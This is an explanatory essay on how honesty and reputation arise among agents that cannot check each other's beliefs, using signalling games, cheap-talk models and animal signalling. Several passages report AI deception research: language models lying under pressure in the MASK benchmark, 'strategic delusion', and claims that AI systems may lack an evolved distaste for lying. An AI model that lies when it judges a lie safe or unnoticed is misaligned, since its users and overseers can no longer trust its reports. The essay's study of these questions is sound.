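# Why agents that cannot verify each other's beliefs come to value honesty and reputation

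## Why unverifiable beliefs are a problem

An agent is honest when what it says matches what it believes. In game theory and related fields, an agent is anything that acts on information to pursue an aim, such as a person, animal, firm or computer program. People rely on each other's word when they follow directions, buy used goods or take medical advice, even though they cannot directly check what the speaker believes. Evolutionary theory and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, together explain how honesty can develop anyway. But if honesty grew out of the need for trust among agents that cannot inspect each other's beliefs, it may have no basis where that need is missing.

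### Honesty, truth and lies

An agent is honest when it says what it believes and truthful when what it says is true, so it can be either one without the other. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which does not require that a lie be false. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta is lying, because he believes this is false and wants to mislead them, but the comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him.

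The definition is also narrow in another way. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for a fortnight. He has, but she also went out with him the night before. Mary misleads John without lying to him. Silence is no lie either, unless the parties have agreed that it stands for a statement. (The entry uses "truthful" for statements that match the speaker's belief, which are honest statements in the terms above.)

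*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a speaker as honest if it believes every statement it makes, truthful if every statement it makes is true, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A speaker that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. So someone who catches a speaker in a falsehood learns only that the speaker said something it did not believe, believed something false, or both.

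Suppose that a scout tells a partner which of two valleys, east or west, has food, and that fog sometimes misleads the scout. Four things can happen when the scout believes that the food is in the east:

| The scout reports | The food is in the | The report is | The partner finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| east | east | honest and true | food |
| east | west | honest and false (an error) | nothing |
| west | east | a lie, and false | nothing |
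| west | west | a lie, and true | food |

A partner who walks to the valley the scout named can check whether food is there, but not whether the scout was honest. If the valley is empty, the scout may have lied or made a mistake, and even finding food does not prove that the scout was honest. Verifying the scout's belief would require evidence of what it thought when it spoke, and there is none in the valley. Similarly, rain on a day that a forecaster said would be dry shows that she was wrong, but proving that she lied would require evidence that she expected rain.

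Evans and colleagues conclude that rules for AI systems should aim at truthfulness first, because an outsider can compare a statement with the world without deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. If a rule rewards only honesty, they add, a system that benefits from saying something false has an incentive to come to believe it, which they call "strategic delusion". But a standard of truth helps only those who can check the facts, and someone who receives a report usually can't do so until after acting on it, since anyone who could see the facts beforehand would not need the report.

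Observers can sometimes infer a belief from conduct. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried this on 30 large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. They asked each model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and separately put it in a setting that gave it a reason to answer differently. They counted a lie when the neutral answers agreed with each other but the answer under pressure contradicted them. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The leading models of early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of cases, though newer models may do better or worse. The results show that accuracy and honesty are separate traits, and Ren and colleagues point out that many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy.

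One way to check a model's honesty is to compare its answer with the belief implied by its other statements. A model with a consistent reason to give the same false answer in its other statements too would appear honest but mistaken. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), techniques for examining the inside of a model can sometimes determine what it assesses to be true. Without that insight, researchers have no operational definition of honesty.

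### The scout's temptation

In game theory, the scout is a sender, the agent that knows something and reports it, and the partner is a receiver, the agent that acts on the report. Each valley is equally likely to have the food, so a partner who ignores the scout picks the right one half the time. The partner gives the scout some help in return for reports. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to an agent, whether measured in meals, money or offspring. An honest partnership raises the scout's payoff by 3 a round compared with working alone. If the scout names the empty valley and the partner believes it, the scout gets the partner's help and all of the food, for a one-time extra payoff of 4.

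If the two meet only once, the scout gets 7 from lying and 3 from reporting honestly. Honest reports to a trusting partner are then not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone, because the scout gains 4 by lying. A partner who can work this out has no reason to help or to listen, so the scout ends up with 0. This happens even to a scout that would have reported honestly, because it cannot show that it would. The hidden belief therefore leaves the honest scout worse off, as well as its partner.

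Not every lie creates this difficulty. *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks* (2021) sorts lies by who gains and who loses:

- A black lie benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The scout's lie is one.
- An altruistic white lie benefits the receiver at the sender's expense.
- A Pareto white lie benefits both.
- A spiteful lie harms both.

A receiver who would gain from a lie has little reason to demand proof of what the sender believes. Receivers are wary of lies that would harm them, and how wary they are depends on how much their interests conflict with the sender's.

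*When Less is More* (2025) describes a game in which a sender and a receiver have completely opposed interests. The sender privately sees the result of a coin toss and reports it, truly or falsely, without penalty. The receiver wins by guessing the result correctly, and the sender wins if the guess is wrong. No fixed pair of strategies can last. If receivers believe the reports, senders win by lying. If senders always lie, receivers win by disbelieving them, because with only two possible results, a report that is always false is as informative as one that is always true. If receivers always disbelieve, senders win by telling the truth, and receivers then do better to believe them again. In the only equilibrium, the sender lies half the time, the receiver believes half the time, and the report carries no information. The scout and the partner have better prospects, because both would like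 the partnership to continue.

All of this can happen even if the agents do not calculate. Selection makes strategies with higher payoffs more common, either because the agents that follow them leave more offspring or because others copy them. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Honest reporting in single meetings is not stable, because lying spreads when a rare lying scout among trusting partners earns 7 and the others earn 3. Selection can even produce deceptive signals that involve no beliefs. For example, the viceroy butterfly resembles the poisonous monarch, and a variant of the coin-toss game can model how such mimicry evolves.

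*The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) simulates populations in which anyone may meet anyone, signals are free and nobody punishes liars. Honesty appeared or disappeared with very high probability, depending on the payoffs. This suggests that selection does not inherently favour honesty or lying, so anyone who claims that honesty evolved has to name the conditions that favoured it.

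### An argument from reputation

The usual candidate is reputation, which is what others expect of an agent on the strength of its record or of reports about it. Taken one step further, to settings in which reputation does no work, the explanation becomes an argument with five premises:

1. Agents cannot show each other their beliefs.
2. Each of them gains when others believe it.
3. Where agents meet again, or where others talk about them, a record of honesty therefore pays.
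4. Selection installed a taste for honesty, that is, a preference for not lying that holds even when a lie would pay and go unnoticed. It did not leave agents to calculate case by case.
5. The pressure is absent where agents can read each other's minds, where their interests coincide, or where an agent needs nobody's trust.

The conclusion is that honesty need not arise in such settings, and need not last there.

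A liar needs to be believed as much as anyone, so wanting to be believed is not enough to favour honesty. The prospect of future rounds can give the scout a reason to be honest. If a discovered lie ends the partnership, the scout loses 3 in every round that would have followed, so losing two rounds already outweighs the gain of 4 from lying.

The premise about a taste for honesty is less obvious. An agent that lied only when it was safe would, it seems, do better than one that never lied. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016), a paper in evolutionary psychology, has a name for such case-by-case management of one's reputation, the "calculated Machiavellian strategy", and offers reasons why evolution would have added something to it. One is that agents who calculate make expensive mistakes. They cheat when they wrongly believe that nobody is watching, for instance, and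 their group then casts them out. (Honesty in that paper covers more than speech: it is any choice to give up a gain so as not to deprive others of what some rule makes their due.)

The settings without pressure differ in whether the scout can gain by lying. If the partner can read the scout's mind, it never believes a lie, so the scout never gets the extra 4. If the two have the same interests, there is no extra 4 to gain. In both cases the scout has no reason to lie, even without a taste for honesty. A scout that needs nobody's trust may still gain 4 by lying and loses nothing when the partnership ends, so whether it lies depends on whether it has a taste for honesty.

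### Where a value comes from and whether it lasts

The last step of the argument has a gap because the premises explain how a value arose, while part of the conclusion is about whether the value lasts after its cause is gone. Evolutionary psychologists separate these questions by distinguishing a trait's function from its mechanism. The function is what the trait did for reproductive success, which explains why it exists, and the mechanism is what produces the behaviour now. In *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, the function of honest choices is to attract future partners, while the mechanism may be a wish to think well of oneself.

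A scout that values honesty for its own sake will stay honest even when its reputation stops mattering, whereas one that is honest only to protect its reputation will not. So if selection gave scouts a taste for honesty, that counts against the claim that their honesty need not last. The more existing agents value honesty for itself, the less their conduct depends on the selection pressure that once favoured it.

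Something further would have to remove the value. Selection could do it over generations, because honest scouts pass up 4 whenever a safe lie is available, and liars would become more common as a result. An agent that can revise its own aims might drop a value that no longer served its other aims, but it might equally refuse, because it would judge the change by its current values. Whoever makes the next agents might also leave the value out. Each of these is possible, but none follows from the five premises.

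The premises give better support to the claim that honesty need not arise without pressure from reputation. They do not show that it will fail to arise, because honesty may have other causes, such as upbringing, deliberate training or an agent's own decision to bind itself.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) trace the human "instinctive distaste for lying and cheating" to a shortcut in natural selection, and they expect AI systems to lack this distaste. The essay *Honorable AI* disagrees, arguing that being honourable is "decently natural" and might last as a mind grows. There is also a dispute over whether training many AI agents together would select for honesty as human evolution did.

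## When words can be believed without proof

A message that nobody can check may still carry information if the sender wants the receiver to act on the facts, and so gains nothing by lying, or if a liar would lose more by sending it than they would gain from the lie. Either condition can be enough even if the sender and receiver meet only once.

The scout's report is what economists call cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which an agent may withhold what it knows but cannot lie about it.

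### When sender and receiver want the same thing

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how a signal that means nothing at first can acquire meaning. Suppose the scout and its partner now share all the food they find, and the scout can signal only by whistling once or twice. The scout sees which valley has the food, and the partner hears the whistle and picks a valley. Each gets 1 if the partner picks correctly and 0 if not.

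If the scout whistles once for east and twice for west, and the partner understands it that way, both always get 1. The opposite code works just as well, so the choice between them is arbitrary, as it is with words. Lewis called either arrangement a signalling system. Neither agent gains by departing from it alone. If the scout whistles once whatever it sees, the partner can only guess and gets 1 half the time.

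Lewis's agents follow a convention because they expect each other to follow it. In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that agents that expect nothing could arrive at one too. Suppose that in a large population 60% of scouts whistle once for east and twice for west, while the rest do the reverse. Partners who take one whistle to mean east are right 60% of the time, and those who take it to mean west are right 40% of the time, so the first kind becomes more common. Once these partners are the majority, scouts who whistle once for east also do better and become more common. This continues until everyone uses the same code. A majority of 51% would have started the same process, and chance would break an exact tie.

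The process can stall if the food is in the east nine times out of ten, because a partner who always goes east is usually right and gains little by listening. With three or more valleys, a population can also settle on a code that uses one signal for two of them.

A scout that gave the wrong whistle and sent its partner to an empty valley would go hungry too, so the partner only needs evidence about what the scout wants, not about what it believes.

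### When their interests differ a little

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender can tell a receiver when their interests overlap but do not match. Suppose that the scout has found food, that the size of the find can be anything from 0 to 1, and that every size is equally likely. The partner decides how much help to bring. The partner wants the help to equal the size of the find, while the scout wants slightly more than that. If the size is θ and the partner brings a, then

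- the partner's loss is (a − θ)²
- the scout's loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is the extra help that the scout wants.

If b is 0.1 and the partner believes every number, a scout that finds 0.5 will report 0.6. A partner who expects this will subtract 0.1, but the scout will then report 0.7. Exact reports therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

A vaguer report can be. Suppose that the scout says only "small" or "large", and that the dividing line is at t. A partner who hears "small" knows that the size is between 0 and t, so the best response is the midpoint, t/2. After "large", it is (1 + t)/2. For the scout to respect the line, a scout whose find is exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages. The help it wants, t + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two amounts that the partner might bring:

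t + 0.1 = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 1/4

This gives t = 0.3, so the partner brings 0.15 after "small" and 0.65 after "large". A scout that found 0.2 wants the partner to bring 0.3. Lying by saying "large" would bring 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than the 0.15 it gets by saying "small". The scout therefore truthfully says "small", and the partner can believe it, though the partner learns only that the scout found less than 0.3.

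A third message is not possible here. As *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) sets out, the indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.4. The intervals lengthen because the scout always wants a little more help, so the next message up has to bring too much help to be tempting. Three intervals would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to 1 only if x is negative. In general, an equilibrium with j messages exists only if b is less than 1/(2j(j − 1)). The limit is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four, so the partner learns nothing if b is 1/4 or more.

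*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives formulas for the average losses, which produce these figures for the most informative equilibrium:

| Extra help the scout wants (b) | Distinct messages | Partner's average loss | Scout's average loss | Scout's loss if it were always exact and believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0100 |
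| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

The last column shows that the scout, too, would do better if it could commit to exact reports before seeing the find. It cannot, because once it has seen the find it would rather exaggerate, and the partner knows this.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under much more general assumptions than equal likelihoods and squared losses, the sender in equilibrium still reports, in effect, only which interval the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof of the same result.

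Nothing guarantees that the agents reach the most informative equilibrium. There is always another one, which economists call babbling, in which the scout picks its words at random and the partner ignores them. The scout gains nothing by choosing its words carefully if the partner ignores them, and the partner gains nothing by listening to random words, so neither can improve matters alone, even if their interests match perfectly. In Lewis's game a population can leave this state fairly easily, because partners who listen benefit from any slight tendency to whistle once for east. Where interests conflict, listeners also attract scouts that exploit them.

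### What happens to lies in simulated populations

Several evolutionary models use a game in which the sender privately rolls a six-sided die and then reports a number. The receiver guesses what the die showed. If the guess is right, both get 0, and if it is wrong, the sender gets s and the receiver gets r. A receiver who believes the report guesses the reported number, while one who disbelieves it picks one of the other five at random. The signs of s and r determine which of the four kinds of lie is possible. A black lie benefits the sender and harms the receiver, so s is positive and r is negative.

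*The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* simulates 500 to 1,000 players who meet at random, take either role, and tend to copy players with higher payoffs. *Lying on networks* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2020) instead gives players fixed neighbours, either in rings or in small-world networks, where most links are local but a few join distant players.

| Kind of lie | Who gains from it | Result when anyone may meet anyone | Difference that networks make |
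|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | neither | all senders honest, all receivers believe them | none |
| Black | the sender | most senders lie, most receivers disbelieve | more honesty, if the sender gains less than the receiver loses |
| Altruistic white | the receiver | most senders lie, most receivers disbelieve | more honesty, though on small-world networks only if the sender loses more than the receiver gains |
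| Pareto white | both | anything from no lying to universal lying, depending on payoffs | more lying, if the sender gains slightly more than the receiver |

Spiteful lies disappear for the same reason that wrong whistles do in Lewis's game. With black lies, the sender and receiver keep adjusting to each other, as opponents do in the coin-toss game. In the only equilibrium, senders name the true number one time in six, which is as often as a random number would be right, so the report again carries no information.

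In the game, every false number counts as a lie, even one that the sender expects nobody to believe. Some senders in the simulations mislead receivers just as well without lying. They name the true number to receivers who will not believe it and therefore always guess wrong.

Networks help less than the table may suggest. When a black lie raised the sender's payoff by 0.2 and lowered the receiver's by 1, honesty combined with trust died out if anyone could meet anyone. On the networks its frequency was about 0.1, and close to 0.2 on one of the small-world networks. Lying combined with disbelief fell from 0.8 to about 0.5. Every run that Capraro and colleagues checked for clusters ended with all players using the same strategy, so a frequency of 0.1 means that the whole population became honest and trusting in roughly one run in ten. Such a population is still not safe, because a single new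 liar would earn 0.2 where everyone else earned nothing.

Group size also affects honesty. In *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks*, one sender addresses several receivers, and a receiver's payoff can depend on how many others the sender has fooled. In one version of the model, fooled receivers lose more when others are fooled as well, and receivers who see through the lie gain. With groups of four arranged in a ring, honesty with trust reached a frequency of almost 70%, even though senders could gain by telling black lies. The frequency fell as groups grew and was close to zero in groups of ten or more. When the simulation used records of real face-to-face contacts, the frequency was about 17% for a primary school and over 60% for a scientific conference.

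Chance can also decide the outcome. In the simulations of *When Less is More*, where senders and receivers are opponents, the side with more at stake usually loses. Its members face larger differences in payoff, so they copy each other faster and settle on one strategy first, and the other side then adapts to it. If senders have more at stake and happen to settle on honesty, the receivers come to believe them, and honesty with trust takes over the population. This outcome lasts only because the model never introduces a new liar. So where black lies are possible, these models produce honesty in some runs, but not reliably.

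### Signals that liars cannot afford

Talk conveys no information if the sender wants the same response whatever the facts are. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) includes a game of this kind with two possible states, in which the sender conveys nothing in a single round. Similarly, a job applicant wants the job whether or not she is good at it, so employers learn nothing from her saying that she is.

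In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence described how employers could use education to identify able workers. He supposed that an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. Each unit of education costs the less able worker 1, in effort and money, but the able worker only 0.5, and it makes neither more productive. Suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he would earn without it. An able worker who gets it keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only able workers get the education, so employers are right to rely on it. Education is then a costly signal, which receivers can believe because sending it falsely would cost more than the sender would gain.

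Signaling is also wasteful. If half the workers were able and nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and even the able workers would be better off.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals signal in a similar way. The standard example, described in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, is the peacock's train. Zahavi thought females could trust it as a sign of quality because only a strong male can bear the burden. He called this the handicap principle. Biologists call a signal honest if it is a reliable guide to the sender's quality or need, whatever the sender believes. According to Penn and Számadó's *The Handicap Principle*, Zahavi eventually applied his principle to all communication, including signals between cells, human language and art. Many biologists accepted it after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model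 in 1990, in which the same display burdens weaker males more. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

A simpler model, the Sir Philip Sidney game, comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith (1991). It takes its name from an English poet and soldier who, dying of a battle wound, is supposed to have given his water to another wounded man. Suppose that the two men are brothers and that one of them has water:

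- If he keeps the water, he is sure to survive. If he gives it away, his chance falls to 0.7.
- The other brother is sure to survive if he gets the water. Without it, his chance is 0.2 if he is badly hurt and 0.8 if he is lightly hurt, and the two conditions are equally likely.
- Each brother values the other's survival at half his own, because brothers share half their genes.

The owner of the water loses 0.3 by giving it away. Saving a badly hurt brother is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to him, so he would give it, but he would not give it to a lightly hurt brother, because that is worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If he cannot tell how badly his brother is hurt, the average is 0.25, which is less than 0.3, so he keeps the water even though his brother may be badly hurt.

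The wounded brother could ask for the water, but a lightly hurt brother would ask too. The water raises his own chance of survival by 0.2, and he counts half of the owner's 0.3 loss against that (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15), so he gains 0.05. Suppose asking takes effort that lowers the asker's chance of survival by 0.1. The lightly hurt brother would then lose 0.05 by asking, while the badly hurt one would still gain 0.8 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.55. Only a badly hurt brother would ask, so the owner can believe him. Asking is equally hard for both brothers, unlike education in Spence's model, but the badly hurt one gains more from the water.

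### The cost of cheating

Suppose instead that a badly hurt brother loses nothing by asking, because he is groaning anyway, while a lightly hurt one would still lose 0.1 by imitating the groans. The owner can believe the groans just as before, even though the honest brother now loses nothing, because their reliability depends on what a brother would lose by faking them.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) objected to the handicap principle in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*. They constructed equilibria with free, honest signals for Grafen's game and for a well-known model of chicks begging from their parents, even though the interests of sender and receiver conflict in both. They therefore argued that biologists testing the theory should measure the cost of departing from the equilibrium, not the cost of signalling honestly. Bergstrom and Lachmann had already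 found, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, that free, honest signals are possible in the Sidney game under very general conditions, and that everyone does better with them than with the costly signals in earlier work.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended the objection to a broad class of games in which signals vary continuously. A begging chick is an example. Food benefits the chick, and a louder call brings more food, so the chick would like to beg for more than its parents should give. A further effect of calling on the chick's fitness has to offset this temptation. Számadó and colleagues split that effect into parts:

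- The level is what the chick pays for begging at the honest amount. It can be positive, zero or even negative, in which case the call benefits the chick whatever the parents do.
- The slope is what a slightly louder call would cost. At the honest amount, it must exactly cancel the value of the extra food.
- The curvature must make the chick worse off if it departs from the honest amount in either direction.

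Honesty restricts the slope and curvature of the signal's cost function but not its level. Signals are costly in Grafen's model because it also assumes that stronger signals always cost more and that the weakest males send no signal and bear no cost. Without these assumptions, it doesn't follow that honest signals must be costly.

Field evidence fits this account better than it fits the handicap principle. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which begging calls were far less of a burden to chicks than biologists had often assumed, and in which peacocks with longer trains took off faster than those with shorter ones. The objection does not apply to Spence's argument, which concerned what it costs a less able worker to pass for an able one. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only honest equilibria. It does not show that a population will reach one, or rule out partly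 dishonest equilibria.

### Paper wasps and false badges

In some species, other animals impose the penalty for cheating. Female paper wasps of the species *Polistes dominulus* have dark markings on their faces. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes how the more aggressive wasps have broken patterns, while the less aggressive ones have a single mark or none. The pattern works as a badge that helps rivals judge each other's strength. In Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, Susan Milius asks why weak animals don't evolve the badges of strong ones if such badges take almost no resources to grow.

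Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale tested one answer in an experiment published in 2004. They found that wasps with more broken facial patterns tended to be larger and to rank higher among the ten or so queens of a colony. They then used model-aeroplane paint to make some faces more broken and others less so. To check whether the paint itself caused trouble, they also painted some wasps without changing their pattern, and those wasps did not get into worse fights. Other females were more aggressive towards wasps whose new faces did not match their rank.

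The 2004 experiment changed only the badge, so it could not show how rivals would treat a wasp that also acted stronger. Tibbetts later altered both badges and fighting behaviour. Wasps that looked strong but acted weak met more aggression. Those that looked weak but acted strong met little aggression, but their rivals refused to submit. Wasps altered to both look and act stronger met no extra aggression, and their rivals submitted to them, which suggests that rivals respond to a mismatch between badge and behaviour.

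*The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* cites a theoretical study of the Sidney game in which punishment helped honesty evolve even when signals were free to produce, provided that the conflict of interest was moderate. But rivals can punish a false badge only if they can detect it, as wasps can by fighting.

### Why a statement of belief is harder to back up

A scout can say "I believe that the food is in the east" just as easily whether or not it believes this. Education and begging can be believed because a dishonest signaller finds the signal harder to send or gains less from being believed, but neither is true of a lying scout. Charging a fee for reports would make matters worse. In a single meeting, where a lie earns 7 and an honest report 3, a fee of 3.5 would leave an honest scout 0.5 worse off for speaking, so it would stay silent, while a liar would still gain 3.5.

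A bet works better than a fee. The scout hands over a deposit, which the partner returns only if the food is where the scout said. A scout that believes its own report expects to get the deposit back, while a liar expects to lose it, so any deposit above 4 removes the gain from lying. Guarantees and wagers work this way. But the scout loses the deposit whenever its report is false, even if it was honest and fog misled it. Someone also has to make sure that the partner returns the deposit when the food is there. Bets also don't work for claims that nobody will ever be able to check.

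Lachmann and colleagues apply their argument to human language, whose signals take very little effort to produce. If speaking is this easy for everyone, any penalty for lying has to come from how listeners respond, as it does among the wasps. Wasps can test a badge on the spot, but the scout's partner learns that the valley is empty only after the scout has eaten. Lying is therefore risky for the scout only if it will later need the partner again, or someone the partner has told.

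## How a reputation with one partner can sustain honesty

The prospect of further rounds keeps the scout honest if the future help it risks by lying is worth more than what the lie gains. We assume for now that the scout always knows where the food is, so any false report is a lie.

### The threshold for honesty

Four quantities matter:

- g is the one-time gain from a lie that the partner believes.
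- v is what the partnership adds to the scout's payoff each round.
- q is the chance that a lie comes to light, after which the partner never works with the scout again.
- d is the weight that the scout gives to a payoff one round from now, compared with the same payoff today.

The weight d covers both impatience and the chance of another round. A perfectly patient scout that sees a one-in-five chance of the partnership ending after each round, for reasons unrelated to lying, has a d of 0.8.

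The future of an honest partnership is worth dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). A lie gains g now and loses that sum with probability q. Honesty therefore pays when

g ≤ q × dv/(1 − d), or equivalently d ≥ g/(g + qv).

In the scout's case, g is 4 and v is 3. The threshold is 4/7, or 0.57, if the partner discovers every lie, and 4/5.5, or 0.73, if it discovers half of them. The threshold is the same for a scout that plans to lie in every round until its partner finds out.

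| Case | g | v | q | Lowest d at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lie comes to light | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Half of lies come to light | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| One lie in ten comes to light | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| The lie gains ten times as much | 40 | 3 | 1 | 0.93 |
| The partnership is worth four times as much | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0.25 |

Because v is the gain over what the scout could get without this partner, it is small for a scout that can easily find another partner. More frequent meetings raise d, which makes honesty easier to sustain. Slow discovery of lies makes it harder, because the scout keeps the partner's help until the lie is found.

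The partner also has to be willing to end the partnership after a lie. The two can then fall back on babbling, where neither can do better by changing its own behavior alone. But both would gain by starting again, and a scout that expects to be forgiven has less to lose if it is caught. A d above the threshold doesn't guarantee honesty either, because the two might babble from the first round.

### Known last rounds

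Suppose the scout and its partner know they will work together for exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, the scout has no future help to lose, so it will lie. The partner foresees this and refuses to help in that round. The scout then has nothing to lose by lying in the ninth round either, so the partner refuses to help then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the partnership never starts.

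One reply is that few partnerships have a known last round. If there is always some chance of another meeting, the threshold formula applies. But people also cooperate when they know the end date, and the economist Reinhard Selten thought that the reasoning failed to match what a sensible player would do. His example was a chain store with a branch in each of several towns, where one rival after another decides whether to open a shop. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs in each town are:

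- If the rival stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets 2.
- If the rival enters and the chain shares the market, the rival gets 0.5 and the chain gets 0.
- If the rival enters and the chain starts a price war, the rival loses 0.5 and the chain loses 1.

The chain has no reason to fight in the last town, so the last rival will enter whatever happened before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. Selten called this the chain-store paradox because, intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

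### Reputation as doubt about type

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by making rivals slightly unsure about the chain. The rivals think it may be a type that gains from price wars and so always fights. An ordinary chain can then fight to pass for that type.

Suppose the rivals think there is a one-in-ten chance that the chain is the fighting type. An ordinary chain with many towns left will fight any rival that enters, because sharing one market would reveal that it is ordinary and bring in all the later rivals. The rivals know this and stay out. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson describe, they start to enter only when three towns remain. If they think the chance is one in a thousand, they still stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

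Such a small doubt is enough because it grows each time the chain fights an entrant. A rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a price war is at most 50%. If a war follows anyway, rivals at least double their estimate of the probability that the chain is the fighting type. An estimate that starts at one in a thousand can double at most nine times without exceeding 1. So a chain that always fights will face at most nine entrants, however many towns there are.

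The result is the same if the chain faces one rival repeatedly instead of a series of rivals. But it can fail if the chain is impatient. With the payoffs above, an ordinary chain gives in to the first entrant if its d is below 1/3. The threshold formula gives the same figure, since by sharing the market the chain gains 1 now and loses 2 in each later town.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results with a chain that never profits directly from a price war, but whose rivals suspect that it might follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. The paper defines a player's reputation as what others believe about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. Without any such doubt, the chain's record doesn't help rivals predict what it will do. A rival that is certain the chain will share the last market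 stays certain even after watching it fight in every earlier one. In the model, a reputation is worth more to the chain, and the chain will pay more to acquire one, when it has more towns ahead and cares more about the future.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) analyses a case closer to the scout's. A board fills a post for each of five terms. One candidate is safe and worth 0.5 a term to the board. The other is worth 1 if he does what the board wants and 0 if he follows his own policy. The board thinks there is a one-third chance that he is reliable and would do what it wants anyway. Otherwise he is an opportunist, who gets 3 in office from following his own policy and 2 from following the board's. Out of office, he gets 1 by sticking to his own policy.

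For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate, because a one-third chance of 1 is worth less than 0.5. Over five terms, there is an equilibrium in which it hires the riskier one for at least the first four:

- In the first three terms, even an opportunist does what the board wants.
- In the fourth term, an opportunist follows his own policy half the time. If he does, the board drops him.
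- If the fourth term goes well, the board's confidence that he is reliable rises from one third to one half. It is then indifferent between the candidates and picks each with equal probability. An opportunist who gets the fifth term follows his own policy.

An opportunist who betrays the board in the fourth term gets 3 that term and then 1 once he is out of office. If he waits, he gets 2, and then 3 or 1 with equal probability. Both options give him 4 on average, so he may choose either.

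The board expects about 4.2 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. If it could see the candidate's type at the start, it would expect only 3.3, because it would get 5 from a reliable candidate but would reject an opportunist and get 2.5 from the safe candidate instead. Not knowing the type helps the board here because an opportunist behaves well only while he can hope to pass for someone reliable.

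A known end date therefore does less damage than the backward reasoning suggests. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on repeated games (2024) sets out a general version in which players have a small chance of being committed to cooperation. Uncommitted players also cooperate until the final rounds. The number of these final rounds does not grow with the length of the game, so they hardly affect the average payoff in a long partnership. They still matter to a partner who faces an important decision in one of them.

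### What a patient agent can secure

These examples describe particular equilibria, but Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a result that holds in every equilibrium. A long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once but see everything that happened before. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the player always chooses the action it would most like to commit to. As the player becomes more patient, the lowest payoff it can get in any equilibrium approaches what it would get if it could commit to that action.

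The reasoning resembles the doubling argument. Suppose a scout keeps reporting honestly to partners who doubt it. Each time a partner expects a lie and gets an honest report, later partners think it more likely that the scout is always honest. This can happen only a limited number of times before they start to trust it. The early losses matter little to a patient scout, which then earns close to 3 a round.

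The simple version of the theorem requires both sides to move at the same time. If the partner first decides whether to consult the scout, it may never consult it, and an honest scout then has the same blank record as a liar. Fudenberg and Levine weakened their result for games in which opponents cannot tell different strategies apart.

Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, found another limit. A long-lived sender who faces short-lived receivers and wants to stay credible can earn the full value of commitment only if the best strategy to commit to is an honest one. An adviser, for example, might profit most from committing to a fixed mixture of honesty and exaggeration, such as praising every good investment and one bad one in five. But clients who see a bad investment praised cannot easily tell whether the adviser has kept to that proportion.

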